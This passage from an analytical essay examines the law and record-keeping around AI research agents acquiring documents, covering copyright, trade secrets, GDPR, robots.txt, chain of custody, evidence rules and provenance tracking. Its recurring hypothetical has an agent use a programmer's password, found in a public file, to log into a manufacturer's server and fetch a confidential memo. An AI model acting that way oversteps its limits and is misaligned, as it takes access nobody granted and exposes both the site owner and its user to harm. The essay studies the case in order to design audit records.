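Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different approach in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He considered Meta's downloads of pirated books together with their eventual purpose, which was also training. Neither ruling binds other courts, and neither concerned a research agent, which might open a few dozen articles to answer one question.

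Under Alsup's approach, a record would need to show where each copy came from and whether anyone had paid for it. A hash can't show either, because the same PDF has the same hash whether an agent downloads it from a publisher or a pirate site.

### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Acquiring one is unlawful if you know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery and electronic espionage, but not working the information out independently.

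Collecting public information can be improper if a program does it on a large enough scale. The software company Compulife ran a website where anyone could get life insurance quotes. A hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the public availability of each quote didn't settle whether the collection was improper, because no human could have copied so much of the database by hand. It sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider. A record that listed only which pages an agent had opened would omit how many it opened and how fast, which mattered in that case.

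The plant memo might qualify as a trade secret, since news of an unannounced closure could be valuable to a competitor. The manufacturer would have to explain why its password was in a public file, but a court could still find that its precautions were reasonable overall. The analyst's legal position would depend on what they had reason to know. An analyst who read only the finished report, which cites a public filing, would have little reason to suspect anything, but one who also saw the login in the log would have reason to.

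This gives firms a reason not to look at their own logs. The words "reason to know" limit the advantage of not looking, because a firm that had already caught its agents using other people's passwords could hardly claim it had no reason to check. To help show what a firm knew or had reason to know, a record should include any confidentiality notice on the document and the time a person first saw it.

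### Personal data

European data protection law comes closest to requiring an acquisition record. When an organisation collects personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to tell that person where the data came from and, if applicable, whether the source was public. It must do so within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on before then.

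Poland's data protection authority enforced this duty against Bisnode, a business-information company, in 2019. Bisnode had taken details of several million business owners from public registers. It emailed the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had, and more than 12,000 of them objected to its use of their data. It put a notice on its website for the rest, arguing that letters would cost too much. The authority fined it about €220,000. A Warsaw court later upheld most of the decision but told the authority to reconsider the fine.

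The duty has exceptions, including one for cases where telling people would take disproportionate effort. If an organisation can't identify the origin of the data because it combined several sources, the regulation's preamble allows it to give general information instead. This could benefit firms that keep poor records. Still, an agent that compiles profiles of a company's managers from 30 websites can easily create an Article 14 duty, and its operator will struggle to comply unless the harness has stored the source of each detail.

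### What a website tells its visitors

A research agent doesn't consult a lawyer before it opens a page, but it does meet signals of what the site's owner wants.

| Signal | What it expresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which pages the owner asks crawlers to avoid | Little by itself in the US, more in EU copyright law |
| Terms of service | The conditions for using the site | Binding on those who have agreed to them |
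| Login | Who may enter | Strong, under computer-access law |
| Paywall | Who has paid | Depends on how it works |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Who operates the visiting program | None by itself, but good evidence of identity |

Robots.txt is a text file in which a site's owner lists programs by name and the parts of the site each one should not access. The standard for it states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and obeying them is voluntary. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025), a federal judge in New York compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, and held that ignoring it did not bypass an access control. In the EU, copyright owners can opt out of text and data mining by machine-readable means, and a robots.txt file may be enough.

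Robots.txt was written for crawlers, which roam the web collecting pages, and it works poorly for an agent carrying out a task for one person. Google's tools for fetching a page at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt, according to its documentation. The file also does not work against a program with no name of its own. When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, it relied on its Conditions of Use because robots.txt "had no user agent to name" (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*).

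Terms of service are contracts, so whether they apply depends on who agreed to them. Amazon's terms bind its customers, but Amazon acknowledged that Perplexity was not a party to them. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge found that Meta's terms didn't prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out. Whether an agent was logged in can therefore matter under contract law, even if anyone could view the page.

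Some paywalled sites don't send an article until the reader logs in to a paid account, which makes the paywall much like any other login. Others send the whole article and use a script to hide most of it. An agent that reads the page's code receives the full text without doing anything unusual, so it is less clear that the agent has bypassed anything.

A site can't identify a visitor from any of these signals. Programs usually give a name, but any program can give a false one. Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a digital signature on each request, which the site checks against the operator's public key. Each signature expires, which limits how long anyone can reuse it. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force began to standardise the method in 2025, and OpenAI has used it for its ChatGPT agent.

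A valid signature shows which company's agent sent the request, but not which user sent the agent, what the user asked for or whether the site agreed to the visit. A signature would still have resolved one of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that the agent doesn't identify itself.

### Does an agent inherit its user's permission?

What a user may do, what the user has authorised an agent to do and what a site permits can all differ. Suppose a lawyer subscribes to a database of court decisions and asks an agent to find three of them. The lawyer may read the whole database, but the agent was asked for only three decisions, and the subscription may ban automated downloads. If it does, an agent that copies 5,000 decisions has exceeded its instructions and broken the site's rules, even though the lawyer could have opened every decision it copied.

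Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without Amazon's consent. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute told the Ninth Circuit that journalists and researchers also study online platforms with tools that work through volunteers' accounts. If a site's objection were enough to make using such tools hacking, the site could stop research it found embarrassing. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

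Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon also complained that customers' passwords and payment details were at risk. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued in a brief that news organisations can't stay in business unless they can control access to their content.

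Much depends on whether the agent is more like a browser or a delivery company. Amazon's comparison to a delivery company seems weak for a single purchase, since the shopper is already Amazon's customer and could click the same buttons. But the Assistant sends pictures of the page to its maker, which a browser doesn't normally do, and a research agent can read more pages than any shopper could. The case that an agent inherits its user's permission is strongest when it does roughly what the user could have done by hand and passes the results only to the user.

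Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling in McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. If courts enforce every prohibition, people will have to check whether they are allowed to visit each site, and some site owners will claim more control than they need. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

In the plant example, the agent couldn't inherit permission from the analyst, who had none. Even if the analyst's firm had been advising the manufacturer and had been entitled to read the memo, the agent still wouldn't have been authorised to fetch it with a programmer's password.

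## What would a chain of custody for an agent contain?

To decide whether an agent was allowed to open a document, an investigator needs a record of how the agent reached it. Forensic examiners, who recover evidence from computers and phones, have long kept a similar record called a chain of custody. It is an unbroken account of who collected, held and changed an item of evidence, up to its use. Their rules cover most of what an investigator would want to know about the memo in the plant example. But the rules are mostly written for a trained person who copies the evidence first and interprets it later, while a research agent does both at once.

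### What forensic examiners record

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). Identification means searching for, recognising and documenting potential evidence. Collection means gathering the physical items that contain it, such as laptops. Acquisition means copying the data, and preservation means protecting its integrity or original condition. Under these definitions, an agent that downloads a page is acquiring it, although most people would say "collecting".

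The standard has four requirements for handling evidence. Auditability means that an independent assessor can evaluate what the examiner did. Repeatability means that the same procedure gives the same result with the same tools, and reproducibility means that it does so with different tools. Justifiability means that the examiner can defend every action and choice of method.

The minimum custody record contains a unique identifier for each item, the name of everyone who had access to it, when and where they had access, and why and on what authority they took it out of storage. If someone had to change the item, the record also includes that person's name and the reason for the change. The 2012 *Guidelines* are still in use. A US standards committee reaffirmed INCITS's edition in 2024, and the British catalogue lists BSI's edition as current but under review.

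The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86) in 2006 for organisations investigating their own security incidents. It divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Under the guide, analysts should log every step of the collection, including the tools they used, so that others can repeat it. They should work only on copies and compare hashes to check that the copies match the originals. They should generally preserve an item if they don't know whether they will need it as evidence. NIST's *Incident Response* page lists newer guidance on preserving digital evidence and on cloud computing.

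The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* describes the work closest to what research agents do. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley wrote it for people who use public online material to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. An advance version appeared in 2020, and OHCHR published the final version in 2022. The protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

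Before searching, investigators should write down their question, the known facts, their assumptions and the gaps in their knowledge. They should then record the search terms and search engines that led to relevant material. For each web page they collect, a court needs at least the URL, the source code and a full-page image with the date and time. Ideally, investigators also save embedded media, metadata and relevant context such as comments. They also record who collected the page, the IP address and any virtual identity that person used, the time from an accurate clock, and a hash.

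### How a US court accepts a digital record

A party that offers a document in a US federal court must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. This is a low standard that a party can meet in many ways. For the output of a computer system, Rule 901(b)(9) allows evidence that describes the system and shows that it produces an accurate result.

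Parties once had to call a witness to authenticate an electronic record even if nobody seriously disputed it. Since December 2017, a written certification from a qualified person has usually been enough. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a server log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the person usually certifies by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

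An engineer could therefore certify the harness's log under Rule 902(13) and a copy of the memo under Rule 902(14). Matching hashes are good evidence that the copy in court is the file the harness saved. To show that the manufacturer wrote the memo, the party would need other evidence, such as the manufacturer's own copy.

Authentication also doesn't show that a document is reliable, and a court may still exclude an authentic document under another rule, such as the rule against hearsay. That rule generally stops a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true.

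### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Suppose the analyst told a court that the agent had concluded the plant would close on 30 June. If an expert witness relied on the agent, Rule 702 would require the expert's methods to be reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when a witness without that expertise repeats an AI system's output.

In August 2025, the US courts published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The proposed text, in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), would apply the reliability requirements for experts to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but would exempt "simple scientific instruments". According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

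Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written by the committee's chair, describes mixed responses. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

The committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version also required notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish this version for comment, and it reported the decision at its parent committee's June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years.

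The committee planned to consult technical experts on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged it to ask whether a party could properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

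The committee's draft commentary on the rule is a useful guide for designers, even if the rule never takes effect. Under the commentary, judges should consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party could still show this with an expert and validation studies that found a low error rate.

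The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, because it is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a police officer couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Courts would then use the existing exceptions to help decide which AI statements to admit.

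The committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts already admit some hearsay without cross-examination, including many routine business records, so that objection isn't decisive. Under either proposal, a firm trying to prove the closing date would do better to offer the stock exchange filing than the agent's statement about it.

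The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes. A party alleging that AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of this, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee doesn't think the rule is needed yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the issue. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could become a problem for US courts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). If examiners can't identify a fake by its content, they will have to rely more on evidence of where the file came from, which an acquisition record provides.

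### Saving pages that may change

An examiner can copy a hard disk twice and compare the hashes, but an agent that visits a web page twice may receive different text because the owner has edited the page or the site shows different versions to different visitors. Nobody can repeat the original visit, so the harness has to save enough data for an investigator to repeat the steps that follow it.

A web archive file records a program's request and the server's full response, including technical details that a browser doesn't display. A screenshot shows how the page looked but leaves out most of what the server sent. In WARC, the usual archive format, the request and response are separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a date and usually a hash. Entries can refer to one another, so a reader can match each response to its request. WARC also has an entry type for converted versions, such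 as the plain text that a harness extracts from a PDF for the model.

Many pages load their main text through further requests, and the harness has to save those too. Anyone can also write a WARC file containing whatever they like, which is a more basic limitation. Web encryption protects a page on its way to the visitor, but it doesn't normally give the visitor a signed copy to show to others. A WARC file is therefore strong evidence only if there is good reason to trust whoever made it.

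A second copy from an independent source would help. The harness could ask a public web archive to save the filing at about the same time. It couldn't do this for the memo, and logging in again to check the first copy would repeat the unauthorised access. The best independent evidence for the memo would be the manufacturer's server log, which should show a download at 10:04.

The harness can prove part of the timing with a trusted timestamp from an outside service. It sends the service only a hash of the file, so it can use the service for a confidential memo without revealing the contents. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result. Anyone with the service's public key can then verify that the file existed by that time. EU courts presume that the time is correct if the timestamp comes from an officially approved service.

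A timestamp proves only that the file existed by a certain time. Somebody could forge a memo at 10:00 and get a genuine timestamp for it at 10:04. The timestamp also doesn't show where the file came from.

However, a latest possible date is what an investigator needs when an earlier plan might satisfy the test in *Murray*. Suppose the harness obtained a timestamp at 9:58 for a plan to search the exchange's archive. If the manufacturer's server log recorded the first download of the memo at 10:04, the agent couldn't have added the archive to its plan because of what it read in the memo.

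### When the collector is also the interpreter

ISO/IEC 27037 doesn't cover the analysis of evidence, and NIST places analysis after collection. This separation is a useful safeguard because if an examiner copies a whole disk before deciding what matters, a second examiner may find something the first one missed.

An agent interprets each page before choosing the next, so its early judgements affect what it collects. Suppose the search that found the filing also listed a later one, in which the company postponed the closure to September, but the agent didn't open it. A record of opened documents wouldn't include the later filing, so an investigator could discover the omission only if the harness had saved the search results.

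A harness should keep all the search results an agent receives. It already handles them in order to pass them to the model, so saving them takes little extra effort. OHCHR tells human investigators that they needn't record all their search results, because this would be "unduly burdensome" and prove little. That advice is sensible for people, who would have to save the results by hand. The harness should also keep searches that found nothing useful, such as the first news search in the plant example, because they show what the agent knew before it opened the memo.

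The harness changes evidence before the model reads it. It may extract the text from a PDF, remove menus from a web page or cut off a long document. Forensic examiners already handle such changes by keeping an untouched original and documenting any changes to the working copies. For an agent, the original is what the server sent, and the working copy is the text the model received.

Keeping both versions would help to explain mistakes. Suppose page 14 of the filing made the closing date conditional on a regulator's approval, and the report left this out. The harness might have passed on only the first ten pages, so that the model never received the condition, or it might have passed on the whole filing and the model omitted the condition. A record with only one version couldn't distinguish these failures.

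Repeating an agent's interpretation of a source is harder than checking a saved copy of it, because the same model might respond differently to the same text. The record should therefore include the exact version of the model, its settings and the full prompt for each step. Once the developer withdraws the model, outsiders can no longer rerun these steps, but a good record can still let them audit the agent's work.

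### Records for thousands of items

If each search returns ten results, the typical Gemini task mentioned earlier produces about 800 items before the agent opens any of them, and a thorough one can produce twice as many. If several agents share a task, the total can reach the thousands.

Software can log an identifier, a time and a hash for every item, but a person can't check thousands of items to decide whether the agent was allowed to open each one. A practical scheme would keep a short entry for each search result and a full copy of each page the agent opened, and send only unusual items to a person for review. A harness could flag any page that refused access or asked for a login, any use of a password the user hadn't supplied, and any document marked confidential. The memo would trigger at least one of these flags as soon as the agent logged in.

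Forensic guides disagree about how much to keep. NIST advises preserving items when in doubt, while OHCHR warns against collecting too much, partly to protect people's privacy. The memo is a hard case because keeping it means holding another company's confidential document, perhaps unlawfully, but deleting it could look like destroying evidence.

One compromise is to keep only the memo's hash. The manufacturer could then hash its own copy and confirm that the agent had downloaded that exact file. But nobody could learn from the hash what else the agent had read in the memo. A firm would probably be wiser to lock its copy away, record everyone who opens it, and let a lawyer decide when to return or delete it.

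Passwords need similar care. NIST warns that forensic tools can capture them, and a complete log of the plant example would contain the programmer's password in both the public code file and the login request. In the ordinary log, the harness could replace the password with a string computed from it and a secret key. The same string would appear in both places, so an investigator could tell that the passwords matched without seeing them. The unedited originals would have to stay in restricted storage.

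### The records for the memo and the filing

The table shows what the two main acquisition records in the plant example might contain. Some details, such as the entry numbers and shortened hashes, are invented. Entry 31 is the code file with the password, entry 32 is the login, and entry 34 is the search of the exchange's archive.

| Field | Memo (entry 33) | Filing (entry 35) | Who can fill it in |
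|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Download of a file from the manufacturer's document server | Download of a file from the stock exchange's archive | Harness |
| Response | Success, three-page PDF | Success, 16-page PDF | Harness |
| Hash of the original | 7c1e…90b4 | e52a…1f6d | Harness |
| Hash of the text given to the model | 03d8…c7a2 | b94f…28e1 | Harness |
| Time | 10:04:12, with an outside timestamp | 10:07:05, with an outside timestamp | Harness and timestamp service |
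| Tool | Download tool and model, with versions | The same | Harness |
| Machine and account | Provider's server, programmer's account | Provider's server, no account | Harness, but a person must confirm whose account it was |
| Credentials | Password matching the one in entry 31 | None | Harness |
| Stated purpose | "Check company documents for a closing date" | "Look for a public source" | Model |
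| User's instruction | Find the date when the plant will close | The same | Harness |
| Authority | No permission from the manufacturer found | Archive open to the public | Person |
| Access signals | Login page, "Internal" on page 1 | No login, robots.txt not checked | Harness, with a person or model reading any notices |
| Prompted by | Entry 31, which contained the password | Possibly entry 33, not yet established | Person or model |

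Only the last row of the filing's record suggests a problem. The agent used no password, broke no visible rule and downloaded a document that anyone may read. An auditor who examined only the records of cited sources would find nothing wrong with this one unless it contained a link to the memo. Each record therefore has to include the steps that came before it, even those the report doesn't cite.

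The harness can list everything that was in the model's prompt when it ran the search, but it can't identify which earlier document prompted the search. The memo could have influenced the search if it was in the prompt, but not if compaction had already removed it and everything the model had written about it. The list therefore narrows the possibilities without requiring anyone to guess at the model's reasoning.

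A custody record continues after the download. The harness would log that it sent the memo's text to the model at 10:04, and therefore to the company running the model. If the analyst opened the stored copy the next afternoon, a new entry would record when a person first saw it, which could matter in a trade secrets dispute. If a sub-agent had read the memo and passed on a summary, the summary would need its own entry linked to the original, because it is a new document that might contain new mistakes.

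### Fields that need judgement

Most fields a harness can write describe events inside the system, such as a request, a response or a time. The rest depend on the meaning of a document, the reason for an action or somebody's legal rights.

Authority is the hardest part to record. A harness can store the user's instructions, any approvals and the firm's policy at the time. These are evidence of authority, but whether they were enough depends on laws and contracts that the harness can't interpret. In the memo's record, "no permission found" is more accurate than "unauthorised", since the firm might have an agreement with the manufacturer that the agent couldn't access.

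Access signals are easier to detect than a confidentiality notice inside a scanned letter, because login pages and refusals follow standard forms that software can recognise. A model could look for confidentiality notices, but its findings would be inferences, and the record should name the model that made them. The record should also distinguish "none found" from "not checked". The filing's record marks robots.txt as not checked, so a reader won't assume that the archive allowed automated visits.

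The stated purpose is a declared link. The harness can require the model to give a reason with every request, and a reason written at 10:06 is better evidence than an explanation given after someone complains. But "Look for a public source" might describe an ordinary check or an attempt to avoid citing the memo. An engineer could certify that the model wrote those words at that time, but not that they were the real reason for the search.

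People will also change their minds about some fields. If a lawyer later finds an agreement that allowed the firm to read the memo, they should add a new entry with a name, date and explanation, and leave the original assessment in place. Otherwise, a later reader couldn't tell what the firm believed when it used the report.

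## How can a conclusion be traced back to its inputs?

Each acquisition record describes one item, so an investigator tracing the closing date back to the password has to connect the records for the filing, the search, the memo and the code file. Database engineers have worked on this problem since about 2000, mostly for programs that follow fixed steps. Their methods work well for the parts of a run that the harness controls, but much less well for what happens inside the model.

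### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, also publishes PROV, a general format for provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so the analyst, the analyst's firm and the research agent would all be PROV agents.

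In the plant example, the code file, the memo, the filing and the report are entities. The searches, the login, the downloads and the calls to the model are activities. A few standard relations connect them:

| PROV relation | What it means | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity starts using an entity | The model call that requested the archive search used the memo, which was in its prompt |
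| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity | The last model call generated the report |
| Communication | One activity uses something that another produced | The memo's download informed the model call that requested the search |
| Derivation | One entity results from changing or building on another | The text in the prompt derives from the memo's PDF |
| Association | An agent bears responsibility for an activity | The research agent, for the login |
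| Delegation | An agent acts for another, which keeps some responsibility | The research agent acts for the analyst |

W3C's own example of communication is surprisingly close to the plant case. It has intercepted voicemails informing the writing of "a celebrity article".

The harness can record usage and generation links automatically, because it assembles every prompt and receives every reply. Derivation links are harder to record. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV has no rule for deciding whether an output derives from something that was used, so whoever writes the record has to decide. Similarly, the agent may have read the memo without it influencing the archive search.

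Usage links can at least rule out influence, since an entity can't affect an activity before the activity starts using it. PROV also allows a record to attach a plan to an activity, so the same graph could hold a timestamped plan that might satisfy the test in *Murray*.

Delegation links can overstate the analyst's role. W3C defines delegation as assigning authority and responsibility for a specific activity, and the analyst asked only for a closing date. If the harness automatically linked every activity to the analyst, it would also record that the analyst had authorised the login, which the manufacturer's lawyers would want to prove. It would be safer to link the analyst to the original task and have a person assess the login. The harness's links could go in one PROV bundle, a set of statements with its own provenance, and an investigator's conclusions in another, under the investigator's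 name.

PROV has no relation for recording that one item supports or contradicts another. Wang and colleagues add both, and divide influence into narrower kinds. Their scheme could record that the memo triggered the archive search and that the filing supports the date. They also redefine PROV's invalidation link. If the company later postponed the closure to September, the new filing would invalidate the old one, which would stay in the graph but be marked as no longer reliable.

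### Lineage in data pipelines

Companies that move data between many databases often track it with OpenLineage, an open standard. OpenLineage's *Object Model* has three main parts. A job is a defined piece of work, such as a nightly query. A run is one execution of the job, and a dataset is usually a table. When a run starts or finishes, software sends an update listing the run's input and output datasets, and a server combines the updates into a graph.

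Listing inputs and outputs can create false links. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* describes a job that reads a table of customers and a table of orders, then writes a separate summary of each. If tracking software connects every input to every output, it shows four links where only two exist. A newer part of the standard therefore lets a job list the real links. A research report would have the same problem on a larger scale. An agent that opened 40 pages and wrote 60 sentences would have 2,400 possible links between them, most of them false.

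OpenLineage also distinguishes direct sources from indirect ones. In an example from Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026), a query calculates total revenue by adding up the prices of orders whose status passes a filter. The price column is a direct source because its values go into the total. The status column is an indirect source because its values determine which orders count but don't appear in the total themselves. If the memo led the agent to the filing, it affected the report in a similar way.

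Presto, which runs database queries, can record both kinds of link because the query's text contains the filter. An agent's log has no equivalent text linking the memo to the search.

### Logs of model calls

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, is developing a common vocabulary for the logs of AI systems. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans can nest, so a tool call can appear inside the agent step that made it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that later versions added a span for retrieving documents.

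A shared vocabulary would let an investigator use the same software on logs from different products, but it is still unfinished. The OpenTelemetry project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The nesting of operations in a log shows which operation contained another, but not which one prompted another.

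*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for AI agents, their tools, prompts, model calls and replies. A programmer adds a short marker to each tool's code and calls the model through a wrapper, and the software records the links during the run. The team tried this on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the printed part, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible decisions, another program scores them, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice is an input to the next, so one mistake could affect thousands of later layers.

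The evaluation consisted of five example queries. Users could trace a decision back to the original sensor data, retrieve the prompt and reply behind a surprising choice, or follow a bad choice forward to the layers after it. With similar queries in the plant example, an investigator could trace the report back to the memo and the password file, then work forward from the memo to list everything that might need review.

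Souza and colleagues reported no figures for how accurate the links were or how much recording slowed the system. Their query about how a decision influenced later ones follows usage and generation links, so it would also return later decisions that took the earlier one as input but weren't affected by it. The evaluation shows that users can run such queries, but it doesn't test whether the answers are correct.

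### An algebra for sources

A graph may connect a conclusion to two documents without showing whether the conclusion needs both, which matters if somebody has to discard one. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) solved this problem for a large class of database queries by attaching a formula to every result.

Each row of the database gets a letter. If a query combines two rows to produce a result, it multiplies their letters. If it can produce the same result in more than one way, it adds the alternatives. The number 0 stands for data that is absent and 1 for data that is always available, as *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains. A semiring is any set of values with addition and multiplication that follow these familiar rules, even without subtraction.

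In the paper's main example, a query on a table with three rows, p, r and s, gives several results. Two of them depend on the same rows but in different ways:

| Result | Rows that contributed | Formula | Formula if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d, e) | r and s | 2r² + rs | 0 |
| (f, e) | r and s | 2s² + rs | 2s² |

The second formula means that the query can reach (f, e) in three ways. Two use row s twice, and the third uses r and s together. If r is unreliable, (f, e) remains because the database can still compute it from s, but the other result is lost. A list of contributing rows wouldn't show this difference because it would be the same for both results.

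Substituting other values into the formulas gives other information about the results. If the table contains five copies of row r and one of row s, the first formula gives 2 × 5² + 5 × 1 = 55, which is the number of copies of (d, e) in the result. If the values are true and false instead of numbers, addition becomes "or", multiplication becomes "and", and the formula shows whether a result still holds.

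Green and colleagues proved that a system can compute the formula once and fill in the values later. An auditor therefore doesn't need to know in advance which source will cause trouble. The researchers wanted this for databases that several organisations share. In their 2007 slides, they list two aims: letting users set conditions on which data to trust, and working out what else must be deleted when somebody deletes a row.

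Addition and multiplication can't express the results of some database queries, which depend on a row being absent, so *ProvSQL* (2025), a current system built on the same ideas, uses an extended algebra with a form of subtraction. Research reports contain similar claims. For example, "the company has not announced a delay" depends on there being no document that says otherwise, so no combination of documents the agent found could express what the claim is based on.

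### The memo and the filing as a formula

What follows is only an illustration, because no database query produced the report on the plant. Let m be the memo and f the filing. If only their content counts, either document is enough to establish the date:

date = m + f

If the firm has to discard the memo, it sets m to 0. That leaves f, so the date still stands.

Now suppose the memo also prompted the search for the filing. The agent could reach the date through the memo alone or through the memo and the filing together:

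date = m + mf

Setting m to 0 now makes the whole formula 0. If we only need to know whether a result survives, the formula simplifies to m, because the memo was enough without the filing. *PUG* (2018), a system that explains database results, simplifies p + pqr to p in the same way.

The two formulas are compatible because the first is about support and the second is about acquisition. The second shows that this agent could get the date only through the memo.

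The formula can also include later work. If a new agent that has never received the memo also finds the filing, the formula for the date becomes m + mf + f. Setting m to 0 then leaves f. Adding the code file as c traces the problem back past the memo. The first agent needed the password from that file to get the memo, so its formula becomes cm + cmf, and everything it found depends on c.

To know which formula applies, an investigator first has to work out whether the memo prompted the search, which this algebra cannot establish.

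### Running the task again without the memo

Some earlier research machines were easier to audit. Ding and colleagues describe Adam, a robot scientist from the 2000s that logged its hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form. A language model, by contrast, produces each reply from the whole prompt, and any part of the prompt may affect any word, so a log can't show what shaped the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to log at the level of individual steps and spend the rest of their budget on making runs replayable and on a consistent procedure for people to judge whether sources support claims.

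In the plant example, the investigator would need the harness to have saved the agent's state at 10:05, after it read the memo and before it searched the archive. The investigator could restart the agent from there many times, leaving the memo in half the runs and replacing it with an irrelevant document in the others. The effect of the memo is:

effect = P(agent searches the archive | memo present) − P(agent searches the archive | memo removed)

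Suppose the agent searches the archive in 18 of 20 runs with the memo and 6 of 20 without it. The memo then raises the search rate from 30% to 90%, an increase of 60 percentage points. If the memo never prevents a search, about two thirds (60 ÷ 90) of the searches in runs with the memo happened because of it. But no number of reruns can show whether the search in the original run was one of them.

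The investigator also has to remove everything the memo led the model to write. A note such as "closes 30 June, find public source" would probably prompt the search just as well. The replay should use the harness's saved copies of web pages.

Removing one item at a time can miss an influence. Suppose a news story had mentioned a forthcoming filing, and either the story or the memo would have been enough to send the agent to the archive. If the investigator removed only one of them, the agent would still go to the archive. Detecting their influence would require removing both. There are 1,023 ways to remove one or more of ten suspicious items, so in practice someone has to decide which combinations are worth testing.

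### Facts learned in training

Removing a document from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The agent had probably learned there that listed companies publish filings, which may be why it considered the archive. If a model has also learned the fact it needs, it can write the answer without calling a tool, and the harness will have no acquisition record for that fact.

OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, can find some possible sources for a model's answer. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match parts of the answer word for word, then displays the matching documents within seconds.

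Finding a model's exact words in a training document doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document, because thousands of others may state the same fact in different words. A common phrase may also match by coincidence, and a search for exact words misses paraphrases. Outsiders can't run this search for most commercial models, because the developers don't release the training data.

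Cruder checks are available for any model. An investigator can ask the model the same question with its tools switched off. A correct answer would show that training could have supplied the fact, though not that it did in the original run. Dates can sometimes rule out training as the source. If the manufacturer decided to close the plant after the developer had finished collecting training data, the model must have got the closing date some other way, or guessed.

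### Labels that travel with the data

A harness can also track influence during a run by labeling each item and copying the label to whatever the model produces from that item. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues published in 2025, uses confidentiality labels, which limit where information may go, and integrity labels, which show whether it came from a trusted source. Wang and colleagues explain that FIDES enforces these labels while the agent is running. It could, for example, block an email if the recipient's address came from an untrusted web page. A research agent's harness could add a third label for items obtained without permission.

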